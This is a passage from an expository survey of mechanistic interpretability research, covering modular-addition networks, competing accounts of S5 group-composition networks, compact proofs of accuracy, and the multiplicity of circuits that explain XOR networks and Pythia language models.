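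Yip and colleagues found the reason in a part of the neurons' input that looked like noise. For most neurons, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the input. But the largest of the remaining components is almost always at exactly twice that frequency, and its phase is also related to the main one. It adds a term to the scores that is proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

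When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the score of the correct answer just where the main term fails. Suppose, for illustration, the main term has a strength of 10 and the second a strength of 3. The main term alone gives the correct answer a score between 0 and 10, depending on how far apart a and b are. Together, the two terms give it a score between 3 and a little over 7. The second term therefore makes the scores more even, so they look like those of a clock.

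The remaining 4% in such a neuron helps with the inputs that are hardest for the network, but a researcher who described the neuron as "tuned to one frequency" would have put it down to noise. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, removing the residual improved the answers. A conclusion about the residual in one network therefore may not hold for another, even when both do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that would cover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how a two-layer network learns its frequencies and then uses them.

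### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo a number is a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In this task, the network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement z that has the same effect as doing y and then x.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the circle account to such groups. One can write each element of a group as a matrix ρ, in such a way that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. On this account, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each answer z the score

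tr(ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a rotation by an angle θ, tr is 2 cos θ, which leads back to the cosine score for modular addition.

Stander and colleagues then studied the same networks and proposed instead that each neuron deals with a set of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the object in place 2 to place 4. The neuron's inputs cancel when the correct answer belongs to its set. Otherwise, the neuron can fire, which raises the network's confidence in answers outside the set.

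Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two accounts. They concluded that both groups had found real properties of the neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the right answer. The first account left the matrix multiplication unexplained, and the second left many weights undetermined. A neuron could fit the second account by being silent on its own set but also be silent on many other inputs, and a network of such neurons would perform badly.

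The account that Wu and colleagues propose is easiest to follow in its simplest case for S₅, which needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of places i and j. Give each of the five places a number v. The neuron for i and j then outputs

max(0, v[x⁻¹(i)] − v[y(j)]),

where y(j) is the place to which y moves the object in place j, and x⁻¹(i) is the place from which x fills place i. When this neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that moves j to i.

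If the correct answer moves j to i, then y(j) and x⁻¹(i) are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron doesn't lower the correct answer's score. Five neurons can lower a wrong answer's score, one for each object it moves. Their five differences add each of the same five numbers once and subtract it once, so they sum to zero. If the five numbers are all different, a wrong answer's differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and lowers its score. The correct answer therefore scores highest.

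As a detector of "the answer doesn't move j to i", this neuron would be mediocre, because on average it doesn't fire in half of the cases where it should. These misses do no harm, because the other neurons still penalise every wrong answer.

The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional sets of matrices much more often than the other, which the first account left open. Dimension can't be the reason, because it is the same for both. Wu and colleagues calculated that a complete mechanism takes at least 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

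### From an explanation to a guarantee

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a minimum accuracy for the network over all possible inputs. The minimum has to be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation may lower it but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should get close to that figure with less computation. Each step of the program becomes a step in a mathematical proof, so a faster program gives a shorter, or more compact, proof. As with description length, an explanation has to be both short and accurate to do well.

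The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In this network the correct answer always leads the next best by the same margin M, so a single run is enough to find M. Next, the program uses the real weights to calculate D(x, y), an upper limit on how far the real network's lead could fall below M on a given pair. Then

guaranteed accuracy = the share of pairs with D(x, y) < M.

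The residual here is the difference between the real weights and the idealised ones. Tests such as loss recovered average the effect of a residual over many inputs. The proof instead allows for the worst effect the residual could have on each answer.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and the networks' accuracy averaged 100% when run on every pair. The proof based on Stander and colleagues' account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof based on the new account gave a guaranteed minimum of 50.4% on average. For 45% of the networks this minimum was at least 95%, and for roughly half it was 0%. The second proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

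The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their account in one of two ways. In some, neurons that should all use the same numbers v used different ones. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution, so they are good candidates for "X, done badly". Others had no neuron for some of the pairs i and j. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as Yip and colleagues' network approximates an integral. If so, they do an X′ that the account doesn't yet describe. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

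A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. The program has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions about the older account may have been too pessimistic. Similarly, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error of their integral was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when it was really 3% to 5%. The errors partly cancel where some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, but the researchers had no quick way to account for this.

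Interventions, by contrast, can appear to support an account that doesn't fit the network. Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering activations, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account can't describe, and the results pointed in the same direction.

Both proofs concern one-layer networks whose task has an exact mathematical definition. Even the more successful account covers only about half of the networks trained on a single group. Yip and colleagues say their approach is highly labour-intensive and would need automated tools to be practical. No formula defines the right next word for a language model, so a proof about one would have to guarantee something other than accuracy.

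### When several explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list the possible explanations and test each one.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels, making 45,543 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that the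 algorithm predicts. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

These explanations have no exceptions, so there is no residual to study, but they can assign different jobs to the same neuron. Larger networks had more of these explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer. Choosing the smallest circuit still didn't single out one explanation.

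The numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is for larger tasks. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a neuron's label has to fit just four cases. An account of modular addition has to fit thousands of sums, and far fewer short explanations could do that. But the successive accounts of the MLP show that having many inputs doesn't remove the ambiguity. "It multiplies" and "it computes an integral" imply the same output from the layer, and only a close look at the phases of individual neurons showed how the layer works.

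Some of the ambiguity also comes from tests that are too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and a preference for small circuits can't decide between them because they are the same size. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which contradicts the explanation that only A matters. Only the explanation that includes both components correctly predicts the results of interventions on both.

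Other alternatives only restate the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rewriting a circuit's variables in different coordinates, or adding a variable that has no effect on the output, gives a new, equally faithful circuit. Nobody needs to choose between such explanations, since they agree about everything the network does.

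### Competing circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they think others should have to show why the problem would disappear. Several papers examined this question in 2026.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters continue a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. They searched automatically for the connections that matter for this task, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and obtained 75 circuits. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, although the circuits for common and rare tokens looked different enough to suggest separate mechanisms. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of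 their performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences between the circuit diagrams to the search, which has to choose among connections that can stand in for one another. The diagrams alone might have led a researcher to conclude that some components are specialised for rare words. To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to follow one of two distinct rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. But the team didn't look at features inside a component, so a single head or neuron could still process rare words differently.

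*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from the premise that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, but it reports that the alternative circuits it finds are not functionally interchangeable. If so, the choice of circuit affects what a researcher would predict about the model.

How often alternatives exist may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that were enough to produce a language model's answer to a question, and tested every subset of each group in three families of models. Other sufficient sets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A description of one neuron's role is therefore more likely to have serious alternatives if it is based on questions the model answered with low confidence.
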